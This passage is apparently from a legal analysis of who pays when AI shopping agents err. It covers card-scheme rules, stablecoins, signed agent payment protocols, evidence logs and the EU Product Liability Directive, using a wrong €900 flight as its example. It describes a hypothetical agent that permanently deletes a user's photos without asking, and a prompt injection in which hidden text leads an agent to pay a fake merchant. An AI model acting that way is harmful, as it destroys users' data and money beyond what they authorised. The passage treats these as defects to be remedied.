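American Express went further on 14 April 2026, when it announced Agent Purchase Protection along with developer tools. Under the conditions in American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the company protects eligible customers from charges "related to AI agent error" only if the cardholder authorised a registered agent and the agent sent American Express the customer's authenticated purchase intent. Fortune (2026) described the protection more broadly, as covering erroneous purchases by registered agents.

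On that page in the spring, the company promised the protection for "the future" and listed the specifications for registering agents as still under development. Kiplinger treated the protection as available by November, but cardholders should check that their agent is on the company's list before relying on the protection.

If the travel app qualified, American Express would be the only card scheme to cover the €900 directly. The instruction would be for Friday and the ticket for Saturday, so the error would be the agent's. The protection would be less useful if the agent had misunderstood the request and told American Express that the customer wanted Saturday.

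| Scheme | Protection for the cardholder | Protection for the merchant | Who bears the wrong flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa's agent rules | Unauthorised payments, non-delivery | Fraud losses on authenticated token payments | Cardholder |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | The ordinary fraud and chargeback rules | Unapproved agents, and probably fraud losses on valid tokens | Cardholder |
| American Express Agent Purchase Protection | Errors by a registered agent that sent the customer's intent | Depends on who funds the refund | American Express or the merchant, if the conditions are met |

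### The €900 flight paid in three ways

#### The agent types in the card number

In the first version, the agent fills in the airline's payment form with the user's card number, as a person would. The airline does not use 3-D Secure, and the agent is not registered with any network.

A user who describes the problem honestly will probably lose the €900, because the complaint is that the ticket is for the wrong day, and the airline can show that it sold the ticket the order specified. The user might still recover something under the airline's change and cancellation rules.

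When a user says "I did not make this purchase", the complaint becomes a fraud dispute. TinyFish's *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This* notes that these disputes still fall into the same category as those over other online purchases. The airline then bears the loss by default. Evidora points out that merchants can usually prove that the agent acted but often cannot prove that a human authorised it.

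An airline can dispute a fraud claim more easily than most merchants, because the ticket carries the passenger's name and a thief rarely books a flight for the victim. A shop that sold headphones would have no such evidence. Under the rules, a customer who falsely claims fraud may therefore recover money that an honest customer would not.

#### A registered agent pays with a token

In the second version, the agent is registered with Visa and the user has approved its instructions with a passkey. When the agent reaches the airline's checkout, it identifies itself through Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol. According to FBT Gibbons, the agent's message contains a signature showing that Visa has approved it, a link to an existing customer profile, and a coded summary of the payment credentials.

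The airline is now much less likely to bear the loss. If a thief had taken over the user's account and bought the ticket, the issuer would normally bear it. The user would also find it harder to falsely claim fraud, because the issuer could see that the user had set up the agent and authenticated the instruction.

The user still bears the €900, with weaker grounds to dispute it than in the first version, because the registered agent had permission to pay, the amount was within the limit, and rule 4.1.23.10 treats the purchase as the user's own. With an American Express card and an agent that met American Express's conditions, the user would get the money back.

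#### The agent pays with a stablecoin

A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer tries to keep equal in value to an ordinary currency, such as the dollar. Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency company, developed a protocol called x402 that lets software pay with stablecoins on the web. When a website charges for something, the agent sends a signed payment, and the money arrives almost at once, without a card network.

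In this version the user bears the €900 unless the airline chooses to return it, because the payment system has no chargebacks. FBT Gibbons adds that many stablecoin issuers can freeze or undo transfers, but most do so only after a request from a court or the authorities. The US GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins, covers issuers' reserves and redemption but gives buyers no dispute procedure.

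FBT Gibbons concludes that US users would also lose Regulation E's protection against unauthorised transfers. EU users may have slightly more protection, because EU law treats stablecoins tied to a single official currency as electronic money. This protection could help after a theft, but not with a flight the user's own agent ordered.

For the honest user with the wrong flight, all three versions usually end with the same loss. The choice of payment method matters more for the other losses:

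| How the agent pays | Wrong flight, €900 | Fake hotel, €300 | Thief buys a €900 ticket through the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types in the card number | User | Fake merchant, or its acquirer | Airline |
| Registered agent with a Visa token | User | Fake merchant, or its acquirer | Issuer |
| Stablecoin | User | User | Usually the user |

Stablecoins spare merchants both chargebacks and card fees, but those fees help pay for the protection that card users receive. A user who lets an agent choose the cheapest way to pay could give up the chance of a €300 chargeback to save a few euros, without knowing that the agent had made that choice.

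### Why the agent provider bears no chargeback

None of these outcomes puts the loss on the developer, although its agent chose the flight. A chargeback reverses the original payment, and the €900 went from the issuer to the acquirer and then to the airline. The developer received only its share of the user's €20 subscription, so no bank can take the €900 back from it.

The developer would face a chargeback only if it were the merchant of record, and Visa's framework is designed for a different arrangement. Stinson's *Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti Examine Compliance Challenges in New Agentic Payments Framework* (2026) summarises the three lawyers' point that agent providers stand between the shopper and the merchant, while most consumer rules are based on the two dealing directly with each other.

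Registration gives Visa some power over agent providers. Visa decides which ones may take part and could presumably exclude one whose agent kept buying the wrong things. That might prevent later mistakes, but it would not return the €900. Visa could also register only providers that agree to reimburse users, much as acquirers make merchants accept chargebacks.

At a banking conference in November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The chargeback system, however, has no step that would assign the loss to an AI provider.

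### Whether a contract can move the loss to the developer

A defender of the present rules could answer that chargebacks determine only who bears the loss first. An airline or a user who has lost €900 can then try to recover it from the developer under a contract.

This works best for companies that negotiate before anything goes wrong. An airline that connects its checkout to an AI company's shopping service has to agree on terms with that company and can ask for an indemnity, a promise to cover certain losses. FBT Gibbons advises banks to specify in their agreements who pays for disputed agent purchases and who keeps the evidence. It also recommends that banks get audit rights and indemnities from AI companies, because those companies generally do not have to test their models to the standards that regulators set for banks.

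An airline is in a weaker position when the agent uses its ordinary website, because it probably has no contract with the developer. If the airline loses a fraud dispute over the €900, it may have a claim against the user who sent the agent, but it has no obvious contractual claim against the developer.

The user normally has a contract with whoever runs the agent, though it may be hard to tell who that is. Morgan Lewis' *AI Concierge Services* (2026) notes that a booking assistant may appear in an airline's app, on a travel agency's site, in a card company's portal or in a separate service, and that one company may build it and another run it. A traveller who used the airline's own assistant can complain to the airline as both seller and operator, but the travel app's user has to pursue the developer.

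The developer would probably argue that the user acknowledged responsibility for the agent. That should not defeat the claim, because the acknowledgement concerns who is responsible for the card payment, not whether the developer did its job properly. Liability caps in the developer's terms are a more serious obstacle, although EU law on unfair contract terms may stop the developer from relying on them against a consumer.

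The user would then have to prove what the agent was told, win a claim worth €900 and collect the money from a small company outside the EU. Even a willing developer might be unable to pay. If a software error booked 5,000 users on the wrong €900 flight, their claims would total €4.5 million, while their subscriptions bring in €100,000 a month before the app store takes its commission.

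## Who holds the record of what the agent was told and did

The user can recover the €900 from the developer only by showing that they asked to travel on Friday, but the bank can avoid refunding it just by showing that the user consented to the payment. Different companies hold the evidence for these two facts.

FBT Gibbons expects the party with the better record to be more likely to win a dispute and to control how it is framed. If the only evidence is a valid token and a delivered ticket, the customer seems to regret the purchase, but adding the user's original message makes the software look faulty.

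### What each company has on file

FBT Gibbons lists five pieces of evidence that it thinks will decide most disputes over agents' purchases. In the travel case, they are spread across at least four companies:

| Evidence | Who probably has it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction | Developer, and the user if the app keeps the chat | The request to travel on Friday |
| The agent's permissions when it paid | Developer, sometimes the wallet | A spending limit, and whether the agent had to ask first |
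| The agent's steps | Developer, partly the model supplier | Which dates it searched for and which flights it rejected |
| The merchant's terms at that moment | Airline | The fare, the travel date and the no-refund condition |
| The payment approval | Wallet, network and issuer | €900 to an airline, with a valid token |

The app store holds none of the five. It knows that the user installed the app and pays €20 a month for it.

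The developer therefore holds most of the records the user needs, and it is also the company the user would sue. It decides how much of the agent's activity to log and when to delete the logs. FBT Gibbons points out that a platform that keeps no intelligible records influences who loses a later dispute.

A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorised, PYMNTS reported. Merchants' evidence doesn't show that either. To defend a disputed online sale under Visa's rules, a merchant may have to prove that someone verified the buyer's identity, that the goods reached a verified address, or that the device matches an earlier undisputed purchase, according to TinyFish. This evidence helps to show whether the buyer was a thief, but not whether an agent misunderstood the customer.

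Payment and AI companies have designed several protocols that use digital signatures to produce better records. A company or device signs a message with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether anyone has changed it since.

### What Google's Agent Payments Protocol records

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. AP2 centers on the mandate, a signed instruction that sets what the agent may buy, from whom, for how much and until when. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a *checkout mandate*, which covers what the agent buys and goes to the merchant, and a *payment mandate*, which covers how the agent pays and goes to the wallet, the merchant's payment processor and sometimes the card network.

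Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate contains limits for a purchase the agent has not found yet, while a closed one approves a particular purchase. If the travel app used AP2 and the user did not want to approve the final booking, the purchase would go like this:

1. The agent drafts the open mandates and repeats back to the user what it thinks it should buy.
2. The user reads the limits on a screen that ordinary code controls, not an AI model, and approves them with a fingerprint or similar check.
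3. The agent finds a flight, and the airline signs a description of the order.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that order. Both contain a hash of the airline's description, a short code computed from it that would change if anyone altered the text.
5. The airline checks the order against the limits in the checkout mandate, and the wallet checks the payment against those in the payment mandate.
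6. The airline and its payment processor return signed receipts.

Together these documents can prove what the airline offered, what the agent accepted and that the purchase stayed within the approved limits. They can also limit the damage from prompt injection, which AP2's designers assume nobody can reliably stop. If the user had approved only three named hotel chains, the agent could not have used that mandate to pay €300 to a fake hotel.

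The limits are much less useful for travel dates. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines standard limits for merchants, items, amounts, total budgets, repeat purchases, payment methods and dates, but the date limit restricts when the payment happens, not when the passenger travels. A mandate could list particular Friday flights as the only acceptable items if the agent had found them before the user approved the mandate. Companies can also define new types of limit, such as a latest arrival time. However, a merchant whose system does not recognise a limit has to treat it as unmet, so the agent may need to go back to the user.

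A larger weakness is that the agent writes the mandate. AP2 does not cover how the agent works out what the user wants, so if the agent misreads the user, the mistake goes into the mandate the user signs. The user can catch the mistake on the approval screen only if the screen shows the detail the agent got wrong.

The signature may be the agent provider's rather than the user's. Under one of AP2's two models, the provider gets the user's approval on its own screen and then signs the mandate with its own key. Merchants and wallets have to trust that the provider asked properly. In the travel case, the proof of the user's consent would then be a statement by the developer whose software made the mistake.

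### What Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol signs

Visa designed its *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) to help merchants' websites tell shopping agents from malicious bots, a difficulty that arises earlier in the purchase. According to the protocol, a merchant must determine whether the agent is legitimate, whether it acts for a specific authenticated user, and whether it carries valid instructions for the purchase.

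The agent attaches a signature to its requests to the website. Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, describe what it covers. Both write for Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that worked with Visa on the protocol and can check the signatures for merchants:

- the website and the exact page
- when the signature was created and when it expires, an hour later in their example
- which registered key the agent used
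- a number that works only once, so nobody can copy and reuse the request
- a tag that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying

Cloudflare looks up the agent's public key in Visa's directory, checks the times, the number and the tag, and then verifies the signature. If every step succeeds, the merchant knows that the request is recent and came from the holder of a registered agent's key.

This answers the first question well, and the second to the extent that the merchant can rely on the customer details the agent passes on, but it does much less to answer the third. Visa tells merchants they can verify that the agent "has the user's permission to act", but the fields that Lohe and Allen describe don't include an item, price, travel date or instruction. An agent with permission to buy the Friday flight would sign a request for the Saturday flight the same way, as would an agent acting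 for a thief who had taken over the user's account.

### What the Agentic Commerce Protocol's token limits

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI uses for shopping in ChatGPT, attaches its limits to a single-use payment token. The protocol's *Delegate payment* requires each token to have a maximum amount and an expiry time, and to be tied to one merchant and one checkout session.

For the flight, the token might let the airline make a single charge of up to €900 within the next hour. A thief could not spend it at another shop. The session number also lets the airline match the payment to the order later.

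The token is weak evidence of what the user wanted. OpenAI's example of a maximum amount is the checkout total, which suggests that the limit normally comes from the order the agent has already assembled, not from a budget the user set. The request has no dedicated field for the user's instruction. A company could include the instruction in a general field, but nothing requires it to.

### Two records of the same flight

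Suppose the user's message was "I need to arrive in Lisbon on Friday, for up to €950." The agent took Friday as the departure date and bought a €900 ticket for a flight that leaves at 22:50 on Friday and lands after midnight. The purchase went through AP2, with a mandate that limited the price, airlines and destination but contained no arrival date.

If the mandates and receipts are the only records, they show that the user approved a limit of €950, that the airline was on the list and that the ticket cost €900. The bank can prove that the payment stayed within the limits, and the airline can prove that it sold what the agent ordered. The developer can argue that the user never approved a condition about arriving on Friday. The user has only their memory of the message and would probably lose the €900.

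If the developer's log is added to the same documents, the user has strong evidence that the agent failed to follow a clear instruction. The log contains the user's message and shows that the agent entered Friday as the departure date in the search form. This supports a claim against the developer for the €900. The bank and the airline are in the same position as before, since neither saw the message.

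The log could also help the developer. If it showed that the agent had repeated back "leaving Friday, landing Saturday" before the user approved, the developer could say that the user should have noticed the mistake.

A missing log can help the user. In an EU claim over the €20 subscription, the seller generally bears the burden of proof and would struggle to meet it without a log. The user has no such general advantage in a claim for the €900, because national law governs damages.

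### Who can demand the record

#### The user

The cheapest way for an EU user to get the log is to request it under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The first copy is free, and the company normally has a month to answer. The rule also applies to companies outside the EU that offer services to people in it, such as the travel app's developer. The user could send the same request to the store, the wallet, the bank and the airline.

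People can use this right to prepare a legal claim. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a patient who suspected a dentist of mistakes could get a free copy of the treatment records without giving a reason. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection, which could make it easier to refuse people who are preparing a claim.

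The right covers the user's messages and bookings, but the developer might argue that parts of the agent's internal log are trade secrets or not personal data. The developer also cannot hand over what it has already deleted, and data protection law bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. A small developer abroad might ignore the request.

UK law gives people much the same right. The United States has no general federal equivalent, and California's version applies only to businesses above certain thresholds, which a small developer may not reach.

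#### The issuer

An issuer can use a chargeback to press the merchant for evidence, but not to demand the developer's log, because the developer is not a party to the chargeback.

AP2 would give the payment companies more of the record, but not all of it. The wallet and the network may be able to supply the payment mandate, which contains the amount and the payee. AP2 lists only the merchant and the agent as sources for the checkout mandate, which contains the order. AP2 says an automatic way to retrieve the checkout mandate would be very useful, but leaves retrieval, and how long anyone must keep the documents, outside the specification.

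On 1 September 2026 EMVCo, the technical standards body owned by the major card networks, published a draft framework for shared "Intent Services" that would let authorised companies register and retrieve a customer's instructions before, during and after a purchase. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent with a grocery budget of $300 a month. Each purchase may look fine alone, so an issuer needs the shared record to see that the fourth takes the total over the budget. The draft is not binding, and it would help with the flight only if the stored instruction included the arrival day.

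#### A court

Courts have the strongest powers to obtain records, but those powers are hard to use for a €900 claim. In the United States, parties to an ordinary civil case can demand relevant documents from each other and subpoena them from other companies, though small claims courts usually restrict this. In England, each side in a larger case must normally disclose even documents that harm its own case. A €900 claim would usually go to the small claims track, where each side sends only the documents it wants to rely on unless the judge orders more. German courts can order a party to produce particular documents but do not allow a general search. The EU's new product liability rules add a disclosure duty for claims over defective products.

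In England and the United States, if a company destroys evidence after learning of a claim, a judge may count that against the company. A user therefore has good reason to write to the developer soon after the wrong booking and ask it to keep the log, even before deciding whether to sue.

### Whether signed records will settle liability

Companies that design these records make broad promises about them. In March 2026 Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, a record format developed with Google to work with AP2. Fourez (2026), Mastercard's chief digital officer, writes in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* that it captures the consumer's specific instructions and gives everyone an audit trail to resolve disputes "quickly and fairly". Mastercard makes a narrower promise in its technical description, *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, which is that the format provides evidence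 that an agent acted within the scope a human delegated. Google is similarly cautious in its documentation, where it describes AP2 as supporting evidence to help payment networks establish who is liable.

A sceptic would reply that these records mainly protect the companies that design and use them. The Universal Commerce Protocol, a shopping standard that uses AP2's mandates, lists the checkout mandate's purpose as "protects business" and the payment mandate's as "protects funds". AP2's list of who may be able to supply each mandate in a dispute includes companies but not the user. A signed approval also makes it harder for the user to deny a purchase, while the message that would show the agent's mistake stays with the developer.

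The sceptic's case is strong for misexecution but weaker for other losses. If an agent spends €900 under a mandate with a €500 limit, the mandate is good evidence for the user, and better than a card statement. American Express's protection against agents' errors also depends on a record of what the customer wanted, so even a company willing to pay for mistakes needs one. There is also good reason to keep the conversation out of the mandate, since a user may have told the agent about an illness or a divorce that the airline doesn't need to know about.

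A perfect record would not settle who pays. Even if it proved that the agent misread "arrive on Friday", the user would still bear the €900 under Visa's rules. The record would be valuable where the law already gives the user a possible claim against the developer and the user lacks only proof.

The designers could improve that proof without exposing the conversation. AP2 already lets an agent reveal only the parts of a mandate that a company needs. A mandate could therefore include a hash of the user's message, and the user's phone could keep a copy of the message itself. Airlines and banks would see only a meaningless code. In a dispute, the user could produce the message, and anyone could check that it was the one the agent had received before it bought the ticket.

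## Defect, damage and supplier under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The user's claims discussed so far depend on a contract or a payment, but a product liability claim requires neither. The manufacturer of a defective product must compensate the people the product harms, even if the manufacturer was careful. If a defective kettle explodes and burns a guest, the guest can claim from the manufacturer even though someone else bought the kettle.

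The EU's first common rules on product liability date from 1985. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces them for products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. The claimant must prove a defect, damage of a kind the directive lists, and a causal link between the two. In the travel case, a claim could recover the €600 for the deleted photos, possibly from the app store. It could not recover the €900 for the flight or the €300 paid to the fake merchant, however badly the agent behaved.

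### Why an agent is a product and who manufactures it

Article 4 includes software in the definition of a product. According to the directive's preamble, which guides courts but does not bind them as the articles do, this covers AI systems however the company supplies them. The AI travel agent is therefore a product whether it runs on the user's phone or on the developer's servers. The user avoids the argument over digital content and digital services that complicates a refund.

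Under the directive, information is not a product. A reader who follows bad advice in an e-book has no product liability claim over its text, and a company whose chatbot gave bad advice could argue that the same exception applies. That argument is much weaker for an agent that deletes photos, because the damage comes from running the software rather than from anything the user reads.

The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Charging for the software, or taking personal data for purposes beyond improving its security or compatibility, normally makes the supply commercial. The travel app costs €20 a month, so the directive covers it. If its developer built a volunteer project's free code into the app, the developer, not the volunteers, would be liable for a defect in that code.

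The manufacturer is whoever develops the product or has someone else make it. A company that puts its own name or trademark on the product, or lets someone else do so, also counts as the manufacturer. For example, a supermarket that sells an own-brand kettle is liable for it, as is the factory that made it.

*Marketplace under the microscope*, a briefing on the directive by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes a 2024 Court of Justice ruling on an Italian car distributor whose business name included the carmaker's trademark. The Court held that anyone who presents themselves as the producer is liable in the same way as the actual producer, and that the consumer can claim the full amount from either.

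An app store probably does not become the travel app's manufacturer by showing its name at checkout and on the receipt, because the app itself carries the developer's brand. If the store commissioned the same agent and offered it under the store's own name, it would be the manufacturer and would have to compensate the user directly.

The company that supplies the AI model could also be liable, alongside the developer, because a component can be intangible and its manufacturer is liable if the component made the whole product defective. Model suppliers are usually much larger than developers, so a claim against one could be valuable. But the supplier is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the agent's design or from the developer's instructions. For example, it has a good defence if the developer let the agent delete files without asking.

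### When an agent is defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judge this by what the public at large may expect, not by what the particular user expected. They also distinguish safety from fitness for use. An AI agent that books travel for the wrong day has performed badly, which is a matter for contract law, but it is not unsafe in any ordinary sense.

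Deleting photos is closer to a safety failure. The directive makes the destruction of private data compensable, which would achieve little if a product that destroyed data could never be defective. This weakens the argument, which a developer might make, that losing files has nothing to do with safety because the preamble refers to protecting people's "health and property" when it explains the test for defectiveness.

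Suppose the agent was saving boarding passes when the phone ran out of storage. To make room, it deleted 2,000 photos and then emptied the folder that holds recently deleted items. A court would look at all the circumstances, and several of those listed in Article 7 matter for agents:

- how the developer presented the agent, including any instructions
- how people could reasonably be expected to use it
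- the effect of its ability to learn or acquire new features
- the effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it
- safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity

A warning that the agent could make mistakes does not make an otherwise defective product safe, even if the developer argues that the user accepted the warning and gave the agent access to the photo library. Foreseeable use includes use by people who are not paying attention, and many users grant an app full access without thinking about what it might delete.

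The developer cannot avoid liability by showing that nobody programmed the agent to delete photos. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. The agent's interaction with the photo library also counts in deciding whether the agent is defective, because the developer could foresee it.

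Courts will find it harder to decide how many mistakes the public must accept from an AI agent. If one kettle in a million explodes, that kettle is defective because it differs from what the manufacturer intended. An agent that wrongly deletes files once in a million tasks may be running the same software every time. A court could treat the single deletion as a defect, or ask whether the agent as a whole is safe enough. In *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, Nicolas (2026) expects the practical effect on faulty apps to become clear only with the first judgments.

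In this version of the photo case, the user does not need to argue about error rates, because the developer could have designed the agent to ask before permanently deleting anything, and an ordinary user would expect it to. If the developer adds this question in a later update, the update alone does not prove that the earlier version was defective, but the user can still argue that that version was less safe than people were entitled to expect.

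### Liability for later updates

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. This defence would make much less sense for an app whose developer changes it every two weeks than for a kettle that someone damages years later.

Article 11(2) therefore removes the defence where the defect comes from software, including updates, or from a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe, as long as the cause is within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, even if it has not supplied any. If the developer released the travel agent in February with a confirmation request before every deletion, and an April update removed that request, the developer is liable for the April version.

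Control also affects which safety standard applies. The German federal government explains in its bill to implement the directive, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), that if the manufacturer still controls the product when the damage occurs, courts should judge safety as of that moment. An agent that met expectations in 2027 could therefore be defective in 2029 if people expected better protection by then and the developer had not updated the agent to provide it.

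The directive makes the manufacturer liable if a missing safety update leads to damage, though it does not itself require anyone to supply updates. The manufacturer is not liable on this ground if it supplied the update and the owner failed to install it. This exception is little help to the manufacturer when an agent runs on the developer's own servers, because the user has nothing to install.

A developer can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available while the developer controlled the product. The developer's own knowledge is irrelevant. The defence would be difficult to prove in the photo case, since any test with a full phone might have revealed the problem, and for prompt injection, since researchers had published such attacks well before the agent's release. Member states can remove this defence for particular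 types of product if they justify doing so in the public interest.

### Which losses count

Article 6 lists the damage that can support a claim:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the person does not use for work

The claimant can recover all the financial losses that result from this damage. National law determines how to calculate them and whether to add compensation for distress, such as the user's distress during the weeks spent believing that the family photos were gone.

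#### Deleted photos

The directive gives the cost of restoring data as one example of a loss, which closely matches the €600. The German government adds that data includes images, and its bill lets the injured person claim the cost of restoration instead of leaving the repair to the manufacturer.

Using something for both personal and work purposes rules out a claim for data but not for objects. A user could claim for a phone that the agent ruined even if they also needed it for work, but could not claim for deleted photos that they also needed for work. A freelance photographer who keeps family and client pictures in one library would have to separate them to claim for the family pictures.

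A user who can restore the photos from a backup at no cost has usually lost nothing that the directive compensates. If there is no backup, the user has a claim, but the developer might argue that failing to keep one was careless, since Article 13 lets courts reduce compensation when the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. Many people don't back up their photos, so it is uncertain how far a court would reduce the €600 for that reason.

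The user also benefits because claimants no longer lose the first €500 of property damage, as Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung*. If that deduction had applied to the photos, the user would have received only €100, hardly enough to justify a letter from a lawyer.

#### Wrong flight and fake merchant

Pure economic loss is money lost without injury to a person or damage to property or data. The directive's preamble lists pure economic loss, privacy violations and discrimination as examples of damage that does not by itself create liability under the directive.

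The €900 is pure economic loss. The agent spent the user's money on a valid ticket, but it did not injure the user, break anything or destroy any data. The user could argue that the bank balance is data and that the agent corrupted it, but this would probably fail because the bank's record correctly shows that €900 left the account.

The €300 payment is a clearer example of how much the list of recoverable damage limits the directive. The preamble recognises that a cybersecurity weakness can make a product defective, and hidden text that takes over an agent exploits such a weakness. Under Article 13, a criminal's contribution to the damage does not reduce the developer's liability. The user might prove both the defect and the causal link and still recover nothing, because the only result was a payment, which is not on the list.

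The directive does cover financial loss that results from a listed type of damage. If the agent had deleted the only copy of a digital travel voucher worth €900, the user could argue that the voucher's value was a loss resulting from the destruction of data. The directive could therefore cover this loss, although it does not cover the loss of the same amount on the wrong flight.

This exclusion has a reasonable defence. A faulty bridge can delay thousands of drivers and cost each of them money, and if the builder had to compensate them all, the claims could far exceed the cost of the bridge. Lawmakers and courts often leave such losses to contracts, where the parties can agree on who bears them. The argument is weaker for an agent whose main purpose is to spend its user's money, because the developer has a contract with the user and can predict that a mistake will cost them about the price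 of a ticket.

The directive does not replace national contract law or other liability rules, so the user can still claim the €900 from the developer for bad service. That claim lacks the directive's advantages, especially liability without fault and the rules on evidence. This gap is one reason people have called for a separate EU law on AI liability.

### How a user proves the defect

The user normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. The user can easily prove the damage with an invoice for €600, but the explanation for the deletion is probably in the developer's log. Articles 9 and 10 deal with this imbalance.

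#### Getting the evidence

A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. In the photo case, the user could show the app's permissions, the time the photos disappeared and the specialist's report. The court could then order the developer to disclose the agent's log for that day.

Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and judges have to protect trade secrets. The developer would not have to disclose all its source code to explain one deletion, but the court can require it to present the evidence in an understandable form. According to the preamble, the defendant may even have to create a new document by compiling the evidence it holds, such as a readable summary of thousands of log entries. Defendants can also request evidence from claimants, so the developer might ask to see the user's messages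 and backup settings.

The German government expects disclosure to cost companies little. It assumes about 10,000 product liability cases a year in Germany, with disclosure requests in a tenth of them. At 40 minutes per request, companies would spend about €26,000 a year in total. That may be enough time to find a test certificate for a simple product, but it seems optimistic for reconstructing what an AI agent did and why.

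The German industry federation BDI is more worried. It argues that the reform shifts a balanced system against industry and creates a risk of abusive claims, according to an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026). It wants courts to interpret the rules narrowly and to protect trade secrets more strongly. The reform partly addresses this concern by requiring claimants to make a plausible case before they can demand a company's records, so nobody can demand them just to search for a defect.

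#### When the court presumes a defect

Even with the log, a user may not be able to explain an AI model's behaviour. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant does not disclose the evidence it was required to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

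The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle. Permanently deleting 2,000 family photos to make room for a boarding pass might also qualify, but the developer could say that the agent worked as designed and had the user's permission. A product that cannot keep legally required logs also breaks a safety rule, but this would help the travel user only if such a requirement applied to the app.

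Another presumption applies when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and it does not require the claimant to explain how the particular AI system works or why this makes proof difficult. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

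These rules are much better for the user than the national rules of evidence that apply to the €900, because a developer that withholds the log risks having the court presume the defect. The outcome is less clear if the developer deleted the log before anyone complained, because Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. The user might then have to rely on the presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove.

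### Whether an app store has to pay

The developer is fully liable for the photos, but the user might have to enforce a judgment outside the EU. The directive therefore makes other businesses in the supply chain liable too, in a fixed order. It calls all of them "economic operators" except the online platform.

| Business | Who qualifies | When it is liable |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Develops the product or puts its brand on it | If the product is defective |
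| Component manufacturer | Makes a part of the product | If the part made the product defective |
| Importer | First places a non-EU product on the EU market | If the manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Authorised representative | Acts for the manufacturer in the EU under a written appointment | If the manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Fulfilment service provider | Stores, packs, addresses or dispatches the product, doing at least two of these | If there is also no importer or representative in the EU |
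| Distributor | Anyone else in the supply chain who makes the product available | If no liable business in the EU can be identified, and it does not name one or its own supplier within a month of being asked |
| Online platform | Lets consumers buy from traders at a distance | As for a distributor, but only if it appears to provide the product |

The directive does not mention app stores. Its preamble makes an online platform liable as an importer or distributor if it performs that role, so a store's liability depends more on what it does than on how it describes itself. Wallets, card networks and banks are clearly not among the liable parties when they only process payments, because they do not supply the agent.

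#### The store as importer

An importer is a business that places a product from outside the EU on the EU market. Placing it on the market means supplying it there for the first time, for distribution or use, in the course of business. A business can be an importer without owning the product, charging for it or carrying it through customs.

On that wording, the user has a reasonable argument. The developer uploads the app from abroad, and for many users the store is where it first becomes available in the EU. Apple's Irish company also concludes the purchase in its own name, and Google's Irish company is the contracting party when Google handles billing.

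The store can argue that the developer supplies the agent and only uses the store to reach customers. The developer decides to offer the app in the EU, sets the price and grants the licence. If the agent runs in the cloud, the store delivers only the phone app, while the developer supplies the part that makes decisions. Apple's Irish company acts on the developer's behalf, unlike a traditional importer, which buys goods and resells them.

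A court may also hesitate to treat an app store as an importer because of the consequences. An importer is liable alongside the manufacturer and cannot avoid liability by naming someone else. At Apple's full EU rate of 26%, or €5.20 a month, the store would need more than nine years of commission from one subscriber to cover the €600. It could recover the money from the developer only if the developer could pay. Lawmakers might have been expected to say so if they wanted stores to bear this liability for every app from outside the EU.

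#### The store as authorised representative

Apple's developer agreement makes Apple's Irish company the developer's commissionaire, meaning it acts in its own name on the developer's behalf. At first sight this role resembles that of an authorised representative, which the directive defines as an EU business that a manufacturer has appointed in writing to carry out specified tasks for it.

An app store that sells as a commissionaire is unlikely to qualify as the developer's representative unless it also accepts regulatory tasks for the developer. The directive's preamble refers to representatives appointed for tasks under EU legislation, such as product safety law. These representatives deal with authorities and keep safety documents, whereas a commissionaire sells. The store can also rely on the German bill, which defines a representative as someone who carries out tasks in the manufacturer's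 name, because a commissionaire sells in its own name.

#### The store as fulfilment service provider

A fulfilment service provider offers at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching for products it does not own. A typical example is a company that stores, boxes and sends out a foreign seller's kettles to customers.

A user could argue that an app store is a fulfilment service provider because its work resembles warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching. The store keeps the app on its servers, prepares the file for different phones, links it to the buyer's account and sends it. The purpose of the rule also supports the user. Lawmakers included fulfilment service providers because they help products from outside the EU reach the EU market, much as importers do, and an app store does the same.

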